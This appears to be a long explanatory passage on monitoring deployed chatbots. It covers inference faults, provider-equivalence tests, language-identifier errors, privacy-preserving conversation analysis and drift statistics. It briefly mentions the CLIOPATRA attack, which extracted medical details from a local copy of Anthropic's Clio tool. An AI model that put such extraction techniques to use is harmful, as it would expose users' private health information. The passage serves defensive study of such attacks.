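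The third fault involved a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. To choose the next word, a model gives every candidate a probability and picks from the most likely ones. Claude is too large for one chip, so many chips combine their results to find the top candidates. Claude calculated the probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits to save time. In the 16-bit format, 0.3010 and 0.3003 both round to about 0.3008, so they are tied in 16-bit steps but not in 32-bit ones. Because of mismatches like this, the most likely word was sometimes dropped from consideration.

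Anthropic had discovered the missing words in December 2024 and added a workaround. In late August 2025 it deployed what it believed was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper fault. The software used a fast, approximate method to find the most likely words, and for certain batch sizes and model configurations this method returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the behaviour. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and believes it may also have affected Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests. It reversed the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September.

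Before releasing a change, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, then tries the change on a small group first. These checks didn't catch the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Many benchmarks score only the final answer, which may be right despite a stray character halfway through a calculation. The evaluations were also noisy, and three overlapping faults with different symptoms on different platforms looked like random variation. Even a good test would rarely have exposed the first fault, because in early August only about eight of every 1,000 test prompts sent by the same route as users' messages would have reached the wrong servers. Prompts sent straight to a correctly configured server would not have exposed it at all.

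Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers can read conversations, particularly those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers couldn't get the examples they needed to reproduce the faults.

Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the servers that customers use. It added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and replaced the approximate method with an exact one, which is slightly less efficient. It also promised tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy.

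The company described a loss of quality and reported no safety failures. This is only mildly reassuring, because safety evaluations were among the checks that missed the faults. A loss of quality can also be a safety failure, for example if the system drops the "not" from "do not take this with alcohol".

### What government tests found

In the joint government test of ten languages, Singapore ran all the tests, then Japan repeated the Japanese ones and Australia the Mandarin ones in slightly different computing environments. The aim was to assess how such differences affect the results, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij et al., 2025). But the report gives no separate figures for this comparison, so it doesn't show whether the environment mattered.

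The network's earlier pilot, *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, shows that a team could easily blame hardware for a difference that has another cause. In late 2024, American, British and Singaporean institutes all gave Llama 3.1 405B the same school maths problems. The Americans measured 96.4% correct answers, the British 94.8% and the Singaporeans 89.9%. The institutes knew that quantisation, hosting and hardware could all affect scores, but when they compared their code and transcripts, they found that they had set different limits on reply length and extracted final answers differently. After they aligned these, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

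### How to test whether two platforms are equivalent

Identical text is too strict a standard for comparing platforms' replies to the same prompts. In Kaya's study, 8-bit copies matched the original's reply word for word on 7% to 35% of prompts, depending on the model, yet their rates of harmful replies did not change significantly. Results can also vary between runs on a single platform. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports such variation even at temperature zero, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness.

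A better method compares distributions, meaning the whole range of replies that each platform tends to give. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only about ten replies to each of 20 to 25 prompts. The tester collects replies from a trusted copy of the model, P, and from the service under test, Q. The similarity of two replies to the same prompt is, in essence, the share of positions at which they have the same character. With a bar for the average over many pairs, the distance between the two distributions is

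$$D=\bar{k}_{PP}+\bar{k}_{QQ}-2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

Suppose two replies from the trusted copy match at 40% of positions on average, two from the service match at 48%, and a reply from the copy and one from the service match at 34%. Then D is 0.40 + 0.48 − 2 × 0.34, or 0.20. If the copy and the service were the same model, all three averages would be about equal and D would be near zero. To check whether chance could explain a D of 0.20, the tester repeatedly shuffles replies between the two sets, as Sabadin and colleagues did between languages, and counts how often D is at least that large.

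The test detected the change 77.4% of the time in the median case when the researchers tried it on models they had quantised or watermarked. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights, and some differed more than an entirely different model's would have. Only two of the nine companies behind the services disclosed optimisations that alter a model's output. Liang co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose services all passed, and the researchers did not share the results with any of the companies before publication. Each audit cost less than a dollar, so a customer can afford to repeat it every week.

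A failed test shows only that the replies differ, which doesn't mean they are worse. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the test to investigate unofficial resellers of commercial models. It warns that passing does not certify that a reseller supplies the real model, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. A service could match the original on encyclopedia articles, which Gao and colleagues used for many of their tests, and still differ on requests for weapons.

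So for safety, the team also has to compare failure rates and decide in advance how large a difference it will accept. A small test will rarely find a significant difference, so the absence of one isn't enough to show that the versions match. Kaya treats two versions as equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within five percentage points of zero. Suppose the health assistant's team sends the same 500 harmful requests to the server model and the phone copy. The copy complies with 20 requests that the server model refuses, and refuses 15 that the server model answers. The copy's compliance rate is one point higher, with an interval from about −0.9 to 2.9, so it passes with a five-point limit but would fail with a two-point limit. If one conversation in a thousand contains a harmful request, a five-point increase means 50 more harmful replies per million conversations,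 which may be tolerable for insults but not for help with poisons.

Companies that release their models' weights face the same problem when others run the models on their own servers. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, found that its Kimi K2 models performed very differently depending on who ran them. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each provider and measures how often the provider's copy calls a tool, such as a search engine, in the same cases as Moonshot's own service. When Moonshot ran its own service several times, the lowest agreement score for K2 Thinking was 75.81%, so it accepts anything above 73% from other providers.

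In November 2025, two of the 13 outside providers and open-source engines fell below that line. One of them, Chutes, called tools in 3,657 of the 4,000 cases, while Moonshot's own service did so in 1,958. Google's Vertex passed, but only 86% of its tool calls were correctly formatted, compared with all of Moonshot's. An engineer's first attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM also gave results far from the official ones, according to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*.

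Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a broader set of six checks that the company has since released. Moonshot traced many of the bad results to providers and users choosing the wrong settings, such as the temperature, so the first check confirms that a service enforces the right ones. Another uses long maths problems to expose faults in the KV cache and damage from quantisation that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. Moonshot also gives providers early access to new models, so they can find faults before customers do, and plans a public leaderboard. But none of the six checks measures refusals of harmful requests, so a provider could pass them all with a copy like those Kadadekar found, which wrote as well as the original but refused far less.

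All these tests can miss a fault that affects only a few requests. If 0.8% of messages go to the wrong server, a sample of 250 replies will contain about two of them, too few to shift the distribution noticeably. A team can instead send test prompts around the clock by the same route as users' messages. If each prompt starts a new conversation, so that sticky routing can't keep sending them all to the same server, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 373 prompts will reach a wrong server. To identify any that do, the team needs to log which server, chip type and software version produced each reply. It can then calculate a separate failure rate for each combination.

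## How can a team find out what the real context is?

People mark only small samples of a chatbot's live answers as right or wrong, so a team can seldom track the failure rate directly. Engineers often track changes in a system's inputs instead, according to *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 studies by Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025). For a chatbot, that means measuring each group's share of use, the $w_g$ in the formula for R. The system records some of the necessary facts and the team can infer others, but some leave no record.

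| Part of the context | Recorded directly | Has to be inferred | Usually hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Sign-up date, country, stated age | Real age, purpose | Who is holding the phone |
| Languages | The text, the app's language setting | The language of each message | The language the person would rather use |
| Connections | Delays and errors for requests that arrive | Whether the network or the server caused a delay | Questions on phones that never reconnect |
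| Devices | Phone type, app version, model file | Whether several people share a phone | What the person saw or heard |

Someone who would rather write in Amharic may use English because the assistant's Amharic is poor. The log then contains an ordinary English conversation, so the team doesn't know that the user may have misunderstood the answer.

### Joining up the logs

Even facts that a system records can be hard to use. In their March 2026 report for NIST, Rao and colleagues sorted comments from three workshops, held in April and May 2025, and passages from 87 papers into six categories of monitoring: functionality (whether the system still works as intended), operations (whether its infrastructure provides consistent service), human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts.

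Under human factors, the report lists developers' poor knowledge of their users and the underuse of telemetry, the data a running system sends back about its use and condition. Under operations, it lists fragmented logging as a barrier. The report collects what experts said and wrote, so it doesn't show how common these problems are or how much harm they do.

A question to the invented health assistant might leave separate records on the phone, at the guard model and at the company that hosts the main model. Even if each record were accurate, a team that couldn't join them couldn't tell that most of the replies that skipped the guard model went to Swahili speakers with old phones. To let the team join the records, the app can give each request a random number that every component copies into its log. If the number changes with every request, it can't be used to follow a person from one day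 to the next.

### People missing from the data

The assistant's app keeps a log on the phone and uploads it when the phone reconnects. Suppose 95% of phones upload a log in a given week, and 0.4% of the questions in those logs got no complete answer in time. That is within the register's limit of 0.5%, but if the other 5% of phones had as many questions per phone, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.38% to 5.38%. The team should treat each week's figure as provisional and recalculate it a month later, when more logs have arrived. Some logs will never arrive because users have lost the phone or deleted the app.

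People who get bad answers may also stop using the assistant, which lowers its average failure rate even if the assistant hasn't improved. Suppose 10% of users write in Swahili, with a failure rate of 6%, and the rest write in English, with a failure rate of 0.5%. If 10% of the Swahili users and 2% of the English users leave each month, and nobody joins, Swahili users make up only 3.8% of the total after a year. If everyone who stays is equally active, R falls from 1.05% to 0.71%. To detect this, the team has to track everyone who signed up in a particular month, including those who left, and ask some of those who left why they did.

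Surveys can make things look worse than they are. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. If 5% of users are unhappy, and 20% of them answer a survey compared with 2% of everyone else, 34% of the answers will come from unhappy people. The team can invite a random sample and use facts it already has, such as phone type, to compare the people who answer with those who don't. If owners of cheap phones rarely answer, the team can give more weight to the answers it does get from them. This doesn't correct for unhappy people answering more often, because the team can't observe unhappiness in people who didn't answer.

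Complaints and support tickets don't reliably show how often something happens, because a few persistent people can write most of them. Other people stay silent because reporting is too much trouble or they don't know they can do it, as with the Facebook users in Myanmar whose phones garbled the instructions. But one ticket in Amharic is enough to show that the assistant has a user in an untested language. Support staff should therefore pass on any ticket that reveals an unexpected language, device or kind of user, even if it is the only one.

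Account data can also miss people who share a device. Suppose every account belongs to an adult, but on one account in ten a child has a fifth of the conversations. Under-18s then have 2% of all conversations, which is already the register's limit, while the account data show no under-18s. Age prediction may not help much, because it classifies whole accounts and a shared account mixes two people's habits.

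Someone who visits a site can see who picks up the phone. In the Thai eye clinics, researchers could watch nurses photograph patients in poor light, which a log of rejected images would not have recorded as the cause. Visits are slow and cover few places, so a team learns most by visiting places where it has little other data, such as a district whose phones rarely upload logs.

### How often language identifiers are wrong

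The team has every message that reaches the server, but it needs software to label them by language. Researchers usually score this software with F1, which combines the share of a language's texts that the software finds with the share of its labels for that language that are right. A perfect score is 100.

*DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested eight language identifiers on several kinds of text. One of them, ConLID, scored 94.1 on professionally translated sentences but 59.2 on tweets. It scored only 60.5 on tweets in the languages it supports, so gaps in its coverage don't explain the fall. When sentences mixed two languages, the best result was for Basque and Spanish, with both languages identified in 16% of sentences. No identifier reached 0.5% for English and Hindi. The study did not test general language models, which may do better but need much more computing power.

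Many Indians write their own languages in Latin letters, which *The Invisible Gap* (2026) describes as the everyday way hundreds of millions of people use digital services. This can make a model's answers worse. *Script Gap* (2025) tested five models on the same health messages in Indian scripts and in Latin letters, and the models' triage scores averaged 5.4 points lower in Latin letters. On real users' messages in Nepali, the gap reached 24 points. So the messages most likely to get the wrong language label may also be most likely to get a bad answer. If a language identifier labels them as English, their failures count towards the English failure rate, and the team will look for a fault in how the system handles English.

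In *CHALIS*, Tichý and Libovický (2026) tested four language identifiers on text in five Cyrillic-script languages, including Russian and Ukrainian, that software had converted to Latin letters. Three of the four scored zero in all five languages. All four scored zero on Kazakh in Arabic script, although Kazakh is among the fastest-growing languages on ChatGPT. People don't spell as consistently as conversion software, so scores on real messages could differ.

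Related languages cause a different problem, because some sentences are correct in more than one of them. "Je to obrovský problém" ("It is a huge problem") is good Czech and good Slovak. Of 655 such sentences, the language identifier OpenLID labelled 9% as Slovak, while FastText labelled 62%. A team that switched from OpenLID to FastText could mistake the change in labels for an increase in Slovak users.

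A language identifier can also lack a category for the way people write. An earlier version of OpenLID covered Serbian only in Cyrillic, though many Serbs use Latin letters, and half of the "Bosnian" text in one large web collection turned out to be Serbian. Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues (2026) added Serbian in Latin letters in *OpenLID-v3*, but the new version still makes many mistakes. In a small test on Twitter accounts, it labelled 43 as Bosnian when only 21 were, and it identified 29 of the 94 Serbian ones.

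Developers' own accuracy figures for language identification are often too optimistic. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had speakers of 109 languages and varieties label ordinary web text, and found that existing tests overestimate accuracy on such text for many languages. Their test may still be too easy, because they used language identifiers to find the text, so writing that no identifier recognises was unlikely to be included.

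### Correcting a measured share

If a team knows how often its language identifier is wrong, it can correct the result. Suppose 1% of messages are in a given language, and the identifier finds 90% of those but also gives that label to 1% of all other messages. It will then label about 1.9% of messages as that language, and the team can use the two rates to calculate the true share of 1%.

| Per million messages | In the language | In other languages | Total |
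|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Given the label | 9,000 | 9,900 | 18,900 |

The identifier reports a share of 1.89%, nearly twice the true one, and more than half of its labels are wrong. The correction for age prediction works here too, with the reported share as $p$, the 90% as $s$ and the 1% as $f$:

$$m=\frac{p-f}{s-f}=\frac{0.0189-0.01}{0.90-0.01}=0.01$$

For a rare language, the result depends heavily on $f$. It would be 1.22% if the team took $f$ to be 0.8%, but 0.44% if the team took $f$ to be 1.5%. Measuring $f$ to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 messages known to be in other languages.

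It's usually cheaper to ask speakers of the language to read 500 of the messages that received the label. They would find that about 48% of the labels were correct. The true share is then 1.89% × 0.476 / 0.90, or 1%, with a margin of error of about 0.1 points if the 90% is accurate. But the team has to repeat the reading whenever the mix of languages changes. If the language's true share doubled to 2%, about 65% of the labels would be correct, even if the identifier's error rates stayed the same.

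This is also why a good score on a balanced test is weak evidence of how well a language identifier handles rare languages. Fedorova and colleagues cite work from 2020 in which an identifier had a median F1 of 98% on test data. When the researchers used it to collect web text in many languages, the median share of text in the right language was only 5%.

The assistant's register requires action when an untested language exceeds 0.5% of conversations. If the false-positive rate $f$ is 1%, a language that nobody used would appear to account for 1% of conversations and trigger the action every week. Ojo and colleagues measured average false-positive rates on tweets from 0.09% to 1%, depending on the language identifier, so whether such a threshold is usable depends on which software the team chooses.

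The identifier's error rates can also change as the users change. Suppose 2% of messages are in Serbian, and the identifier labels 30% of them as Bosnian. If Serbian doubles its share, the reported share of Bosnian rises by 0.6 points even with no new Bosnian speakers. For closely related languages, the team needs a table of how often the identifier mistakes each one for each of the others. If a third of a language's messages were in Latin letters and the identifier found none of those, $s$ would fall from 90% to 60%. A team that still used 90% would calculate a share of 0.66% when the true share was 1%.

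### How Clio analyses conversations

A language identifier gives the language of a message but not what the person wanted. To find that out, a person or a model has to read the conversation. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic built so that models could do most of this reading. For a parent who asks in Amharic how much fever medicine to give a child, the tool would work as follows.

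1. A model reads the conversation and answers set questions, such as what the user asked for and in which language. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other identifying details. The request becomes a short summary in English, such as "The user asked about a child's medicine dose."
2. A second model converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm then groups similar summaries into clusters.
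3. The tool discards clusters that contain too few accounts or conversations.
4. A larger model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
5. A model checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

Clio then groups the clusters into broader topics that analysts can explore. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. In another test, Clio identified the known topics of almost 20,000 artificial conversations with 94% accuracy overall and at least 92% in each of 15 languages. Those languages didn't include Amharic, Burmese or Swahili. A version of Claude wrote the artificial conversations, so real ones may be harder to classify.

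Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights. In 2026 the company let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, use it to study roughly 250,000 conversations each, but gave them only aggregated results. Anthropic found that a badly worded question could put conversations into misleading categories, and that these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the conversations.

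Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against using the size of a cluster to measure how common something is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, and the descriptions tend to exaggerate safety problems. Anthropic recommends fixed categories for this purpose, which suit the shares in the formula for R. Clusters are more useful for discovering uses that nobody thought to list.

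Counts of rare behaviour are uncertain no matter how the tool produces them. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of the 250,000 conversations analysed contained requests that broke the company's election rules. In a simple random sample of that size, 0.002% is five conversations, and chance alone could easily have made it two or ten.

### Why small groups disappear

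A minimum cluster size protects small groups' privacy, but it also hides them from anyone checking their safety. Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations, and a sample of 250,000 includes 500 in Amharic, ten of them about medicine doses. Those ten are too few to form their own cluster. Because the tool groups English summaries by topic, they will probably join about 5,000 other conversations about doses. If six of the ten Amharic answers are dangerous, they add only 0.12 percentage points to that cluster's failure rate.

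Asking for dose questions in Amharic wouldn't help, because Anthropic also suppresses combinations of categories that fall below the minimum. It plans to raise its minimums substantially, after outside testers linked one cluster to a popular piece of software. The language labels also lose detail, since Clio's 2024 instructions were to use "Arabic" even when the conversation was in a regional dialect.

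A larger sample helps if the group has enough members. To find 50 of these Amharic conversations, the team would need a sample of 1.25 million, which would cost about $610 at the 2024 price of $48.81 per 100,000. It could also select every Amharic conversation from the past few months and cluster only those. And it could publish how many conversations it suppressed in each language, if that number was large enough, so that readers would know how much they weren't seeing.

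Anthropic's own safety staff can see more than the published studies show. For safety investigations, Tamkin and colleagues turned off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and a few authorised people could trace results to individual accounts. They found, for example, that Anthropic's safety classifiers often failed to flag translations of sexually explicit text. The published studies also leave out business customers, so they wouldn't show that children were talking to a toy a customer had built on the model.

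### How much data to collect

Small groups are the strongest reason to collect more data, because a team can't test the assistant for people it doesn't know about. A team can find some of these groups only by recording two facts together, such as that the text is in Burmese and that the phone uses the Zawgyi encoding.

Combining details about users can also identify them. Suppose a million people use the assistant and 1,000 of them write in Amharic. If they are spread evenly across 50 types of phone, each type has 20 Amharic users. If those 20 live in 20 different districts, a record of language, phone type and district points to one person, even without a name. A leak could then expose that person's questions about an illness. People who fear this may stop asking, which harms them if they have no doctor nearby.

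Removing private details reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack that extracted medical details from artificial chats in a local copy of Clio, despite its layers of protection. Anthropic considers such an attack on the real system possible but too difficult to be worth the effort. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from data Anthropic was about to publish, and failed.

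*Urania* (2025) offers a formal guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can change the published result, usually by adding random noise. An error of 20 hardly matters in a count of 40,000 English conversations, but it makes a count of ten useless. Even with this stronger guarantee, protecting privacy makes it harder to learn about small groups.

The team can avoid much of this conflict by separating counts from conversations. To check most rows of the register, it needs only weekly totals by language, phone type and app version, and each phone can add up its own delays before sending them. The team can also count a few worrying combinations, such as language with phone type, and leave out the district. It needs the text of conversations mainly to measure failure rates, and for that it can ask volunteers for permission or pay Amharic speakers to write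 realistic questions. Volunteers and paid writers won't ask quite what worried parents ask at night, so the measured failure rate will be less accurate. For most groups, it seems reasonable to accept this to avoid reading private conversations. But if the team has evidence of serious harm in a group, a few authorised people should be able to read the relevant conversations, under rules that the company has told its users about in advance.

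## How can a team tell a real change from noise?

Measured shares vary from week to week even when the true shares stay the same. If 20% of all conversations are not in English, and a team labels a random 1,000 conversations each week, its result will fall between 17.5% and 22.5% in about 19 weeks out of 20. A result of 22% is therefore weak evidence of a change, although it would be strong evidence if it came from 100,000 conversations. Statistical tests make this judgement consistent, but most are designed to detect any change, and the team mainly needs to know about changes that lead to more unsafe answers.

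### The population stability index

Lenders use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether new loan applicants resemble earlier ones. With $w_g$ for a group's old share and $w'_g$ for its new one,

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_g (w'_g-w_g)\,\ln\frac{w'_g}{w_g}$$

No term in the PSI can be negative, so a fall in one group's share never cancels a rise in another's. When the invented chatbot's use moves from 80% English to 45%, English adds −0.35 × ln 0.5625, or 0.201, and the other languages add 0.35 × ln 2.75, or 0.354, for a PSI of about 0.56.

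The usual thresholds come from Edward Lewis, who wrote an introduction to credit scoring. According to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), Lewis took a PSI below 0.1 to mean no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything above 0.25 a substantial change. By that standard, the chatbot's users have changed substantially.

These thresholds are conventions that aren't directly tied to harm, because the PSI formula doesn't include failure rates. The chatbot's safety claim, that fewer than 1% of conversations fail, stops holding when other languages reach a third of use, but the PSI is then only 0.09, which Lewis would call no substantial change. The PSI can also rise when R hasn't changed. If French falls from 15% of conversations to 5% while Spanish rises from 5% to 15%, the PSI is 0.22, but R stays the same as long as both languages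 have the same failure rate.

The PSI also fails for an untested group, because the formula divides by an old share of zero and the result is infinite. A programmer can replace the zero with, say, one in a million, but a new language at the register's limit of 0.5% then adds only about 0.04 to the PSI. Nobody would notice such a small change, so the team should list new groups separately.

Small samples cause false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of daily checks on census data that never changed, with an alarm whenever the PSI passed 0.2. The alarm went off on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on 1.6 days on average with 200, and never with 300. This is roughly what we should expect. If nothing has changed and there is plenty of old data, the average PSI is about $(k-1)/n$, where $k$ is the number of groups and $n$ the number of new records. Singh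 sorted measurements into ten groups, so 50 records would give an average PSI of 0.18 by chance.

### The chi-squared test

The chi-squared test takes the sample size into account. It compares the number of conversations observed in each group, $O_g$, with the number expected at the old shares, $E_g$:

$$X^2=\sum_g \frac{(O_g-E_g)^2}{E_g}$$

Of 1,000 conversations at the old 80/20 split, the team would expect 800 in English and 200 in other languages. If it counts 770 and 230, then $X^2$ is 30²/800 + 30²/200, or about 5.6. Chance alone would produce a value that large about 1.8% of the time. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if that figure is below 5%, so this one qualifies. (If the old shares also come from a sample, the team needs the version of the test that compares two sets of counts, because both contain noise.)

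For small changes, $X^2$ is roughly the PSI multiplied by the number of conversations. The PSI here is 0.005, far below Lewis's lowest threshold, but this doesn't contradict the chi-squared result, because the PSI measures the size of the change and the chi-squared test measures how hard it is to explain by chance.

Neither method suits measurements such as delays, which don't fall into natural groups. For those, teams can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative curves. If 90% of replies arrived within five seconds at launch and 78% do now, the gap is at least 12 points. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) reports that this test and the PSI have become standard in commercial tools for monitoring language models.

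### Significant changes that don't matter

With enough data, almost any change is statistically significant. Suppose a million users have one conversation each, and the share of conversations in other languages rises from 20.0% to 20.2%. The standard error, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is 0.04 points. The rise is five times as large, and chance alone would produce a rise that big less than once in a million tries. But it adds only 0.003 percentage points to R, or 30 failures per million conversations.

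An important change can also fail to reach significance. The register allows up to 2% of the health assistant's conversations to be with under-18s. If the team checks 100 random conversations and finds four with under-18s, the result isn't significant, because a true share of 2% would produce four or more about 14% of the time. But the true share could also be almost 10%, so the sample is too small for the team to reassure people by reporting "no significant change".

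It's more useful to calculate a range for the true share and compare it with the limits that matter. For other languages, the limits are 30%, where the register requires action, and 33.3%, where the safety claim fails.

| Conversations labelled | Measured share | 95% confidence interval | What the team can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 31% | 27% to 35% | The share could be on either side of both limits |
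| 50,000 | 31% | 30.6% to 31.4% | The share has passed 30% but not 33.3% |

These intervals assume that the conversations are independent, which they rarely are. If each user had 20 conversations, all in one language, a million conversations would come from only 50,000 people. The standard error would then be 0.18 points, and a rise from 20.0% to 20.2% could easily be noise. The team can avoid this mistake by sampling one conversation per user for the test, or by calculating the error from users instead of conversations. R must still be calculated from shares of all conversations.

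### Changes that nobody thought to count

The methods so far need a list of groups, so they can miss changes that the list doesn't cover. If teenagers start asking the health assistant about a dangerous new diet, the languages, phones and delays may all look normal. To detect this, the team can use a two-sample test on the messages themselves, comparing earlier ones with recent ones. The test checks whether two sets of data could have come from the same source.

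A model first turns each message or photograph into a list of numbers, as Clio does with its summaries. The team can then use the formula for D to compare old and new messages instead of two providers' replies. The similarity of these lists replaces matching characters in the formula.

The team can also train a classifier to tell old messages from new ones, using half of each set for training and testing it on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess and will be right about half the time. Getting 54% of 2,000 unseen messages right would be more than three standard errors above chance. The team can then read the messages the classifier most confidently labels as new, which may well be the ones about the diet.

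Both approaches depend on the list of numbers. If a model gives similar numbers to a sentence and its translation, for example, both could miss a shift from English to Amharic.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many such tests on small pictures of digits and objects. They added noise, rotated images or removed most examples of one category, then measured how often each test detected the change. The best method compared an image-recognition model's outputs on the old and new pictures. It detected 47% of the changes with 100 new pictures and 79% with 10,000. A classifier trained to separate old pictures from new ones detected only 21% with 100 pictures, but 67% with 10,000. When a change affected only a tenth of the pictures, even the best method needed 1,000 pictures to detect it just over half the time. A team whose new users are a small minority may therefore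 have difficulty detecting the change.

The tests also found harmless changes. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the sixes in the training set lean slightly further right than those in the test set. The difference is statistically unmistakable, but the model recognizes both. To tell which changes are harmful, Rabanser and colleagues suggest having people label the examples that look most unlike the old data, then checking whether the model gets them wrong. This takes far fewer labels than a random sample. However, unusual examples may be unusually hard, so a high failure rate among them is a reason to investigate but can't be used to estimate R.

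### What happens with real chatbot messages

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, applied similar methods to WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI's models from April 2023 to May 2024. They compared sets of requests using MAUVE, a similarity score that runs from 0 (very different) to 1 (the same). Random samples of the whole collection scored 0.96 against each other. Requests from different periods averaged 0.54, those from different groups of users 0.61, and those from different places 0.05.

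They then trained small models on one set of requests and compared them with models trained on data that matched the test requests. Another model judged which reply was better. The mismatched models lost 73% of comparisons on average, though this figure doesn't measure how much worse their replies were. When the training and test requests came from different periods, the mismatched models lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%. When the requests came from different groups of users, they lost about 87% and won 2%, although MAUVE showed slightly less change between groups than between periods.

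The size of a shift was therefore a poor guide to how much it reduced quality. The study's design explains part of this contrast, because the models for different periods shared much of their training data with the models they were compared with, while those for different user groups didn't. The study measured quality, not safety, and was meant to include only English requests. However, a sample request from Paris is in French, so some of the difference between places may be a difference in language.

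*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) proposes monitoring a chatbot's traffic by topic. Software sorts messages into clusters and checks for changes in each cluster's share of messages, changes in quality within a cluster, and growth in the number of messages that fit no cluster. These three signals correspond roughly to a mix change, a within-group change and an untested group. The paper gives a threshold for the first two signals but leaves measuring their false-alarm rates on real traffic to future work.

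### Why a weekly test raises false alarms

When nothing has changed, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate still raises an alarm in one of every 20 checks on average. A team that ran it weekly on fresh data would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. With 20 groups to check each week, the team could expect 52 false alarms a year, and its engineers would soon stop reading them.

Repeatedly checking a growing dataset causes the same problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a test with a 10% false-alarm rate. The test kept to that rate when they checked the data once, but when they checked repeatedly as the data grew to 1,000 observations, the chance of at least one false alarm soon exceeded 10%.

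The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable overall false-alarm rate among the tests. With 52 weekly tests, each is allowed a false-alarm rate of only 0.1%, so a change must reach about 3.3 standard errors, instead of two, to trigger an alert. The team must also decide in advance how many tests it will run. Singh concludes that Bonferroni corrections substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed counts in the same paper are identical with and without them.

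A sequential test controls the false-alarm rate however often the team looks. One way to build such a test is to bet play money against the safety claim. Suppose the claim is that no more than 1% of replies fail, and reviewers check random replies one at a time. The team starts with a stake of 1. Each failure doubles the stake, and each acceptable reply reduces it by one ninety-ninth. If exactly 1% of replies fail, the average result of a bet is

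$$0.01\times 2+0.99\times\tfrac{98}{99}=1$$

so the stake has no tendency to grow. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most one in 20. If the team raises an alarm only when the stake reaches 20, it has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one, even if it looks after every reply for ten years.

When the claim is false, the stake tends to grow. The alarm would come after roughly 300 replies on average if the true failure rate were 3%, and after roughly 850 if it were 2%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) derives the same pattern for a more general method, with shorter delays for more harmful changes.

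Betting can also detect changes that nobody specified in advance. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that updates its hypothesis about what has changed after every observation. For the health assistant, a language model might generate the hypothesis that more messages now mention fasting. The software bets on that hypothesis before processing the next message, and wins if the new message fits it better than stored old messages do. The method detected changes faster than fixed measures with the same false-alarm rate on three real collections of text and images, including one from an AI tool that writes clinical notes.

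In the experiments, false alarms stayed under control with as few as 30 old examples, although the mathematical guarantee holds only as that number grows large. The team can also use the winning guess to decide what to look at, which an alarm alone would not show. But the method detects any change in the messages, including harmless changes.

### Testing for harm instead of change

Podkopaev and Ramdas designed their method to ignore harmless changes. It tracks the failure rate and raises an alarm when

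$$L_t>U_0+\varepsilon$$

Here $U_0$ is an upper limit on the failure rate before launch, given the uncertainty in the original test. $L_t$ is a lower limit on the average failure rate since launch, and $\varepsilon$ is the rise the team will tolerate. $L_t$ stays valid however often the team updates it, so the team can choose the maximum chance of ever raising a false alarm without assuming anything about how the users change.

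A small original test delays the alarm. If 8 of 1,000 test replies failed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.6%. With a tolerance of 0.2 percentage points, the method would not raise an alarm until the team was confident that the rate had passed 1.8%. If 80 of 10,000 replies had failed, that threshold would be about 1.2%.

Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small model to read handwritten digits, then blurred the digits, moved them or drew zigzags over them. With the alarm's tolerance set at ten percentage points, only moving the digits consistently triggered it, although to a person that change looks the least harmful of the three. People can evidently misjudge which changes matter, so teams have good reason to measure failures directly.

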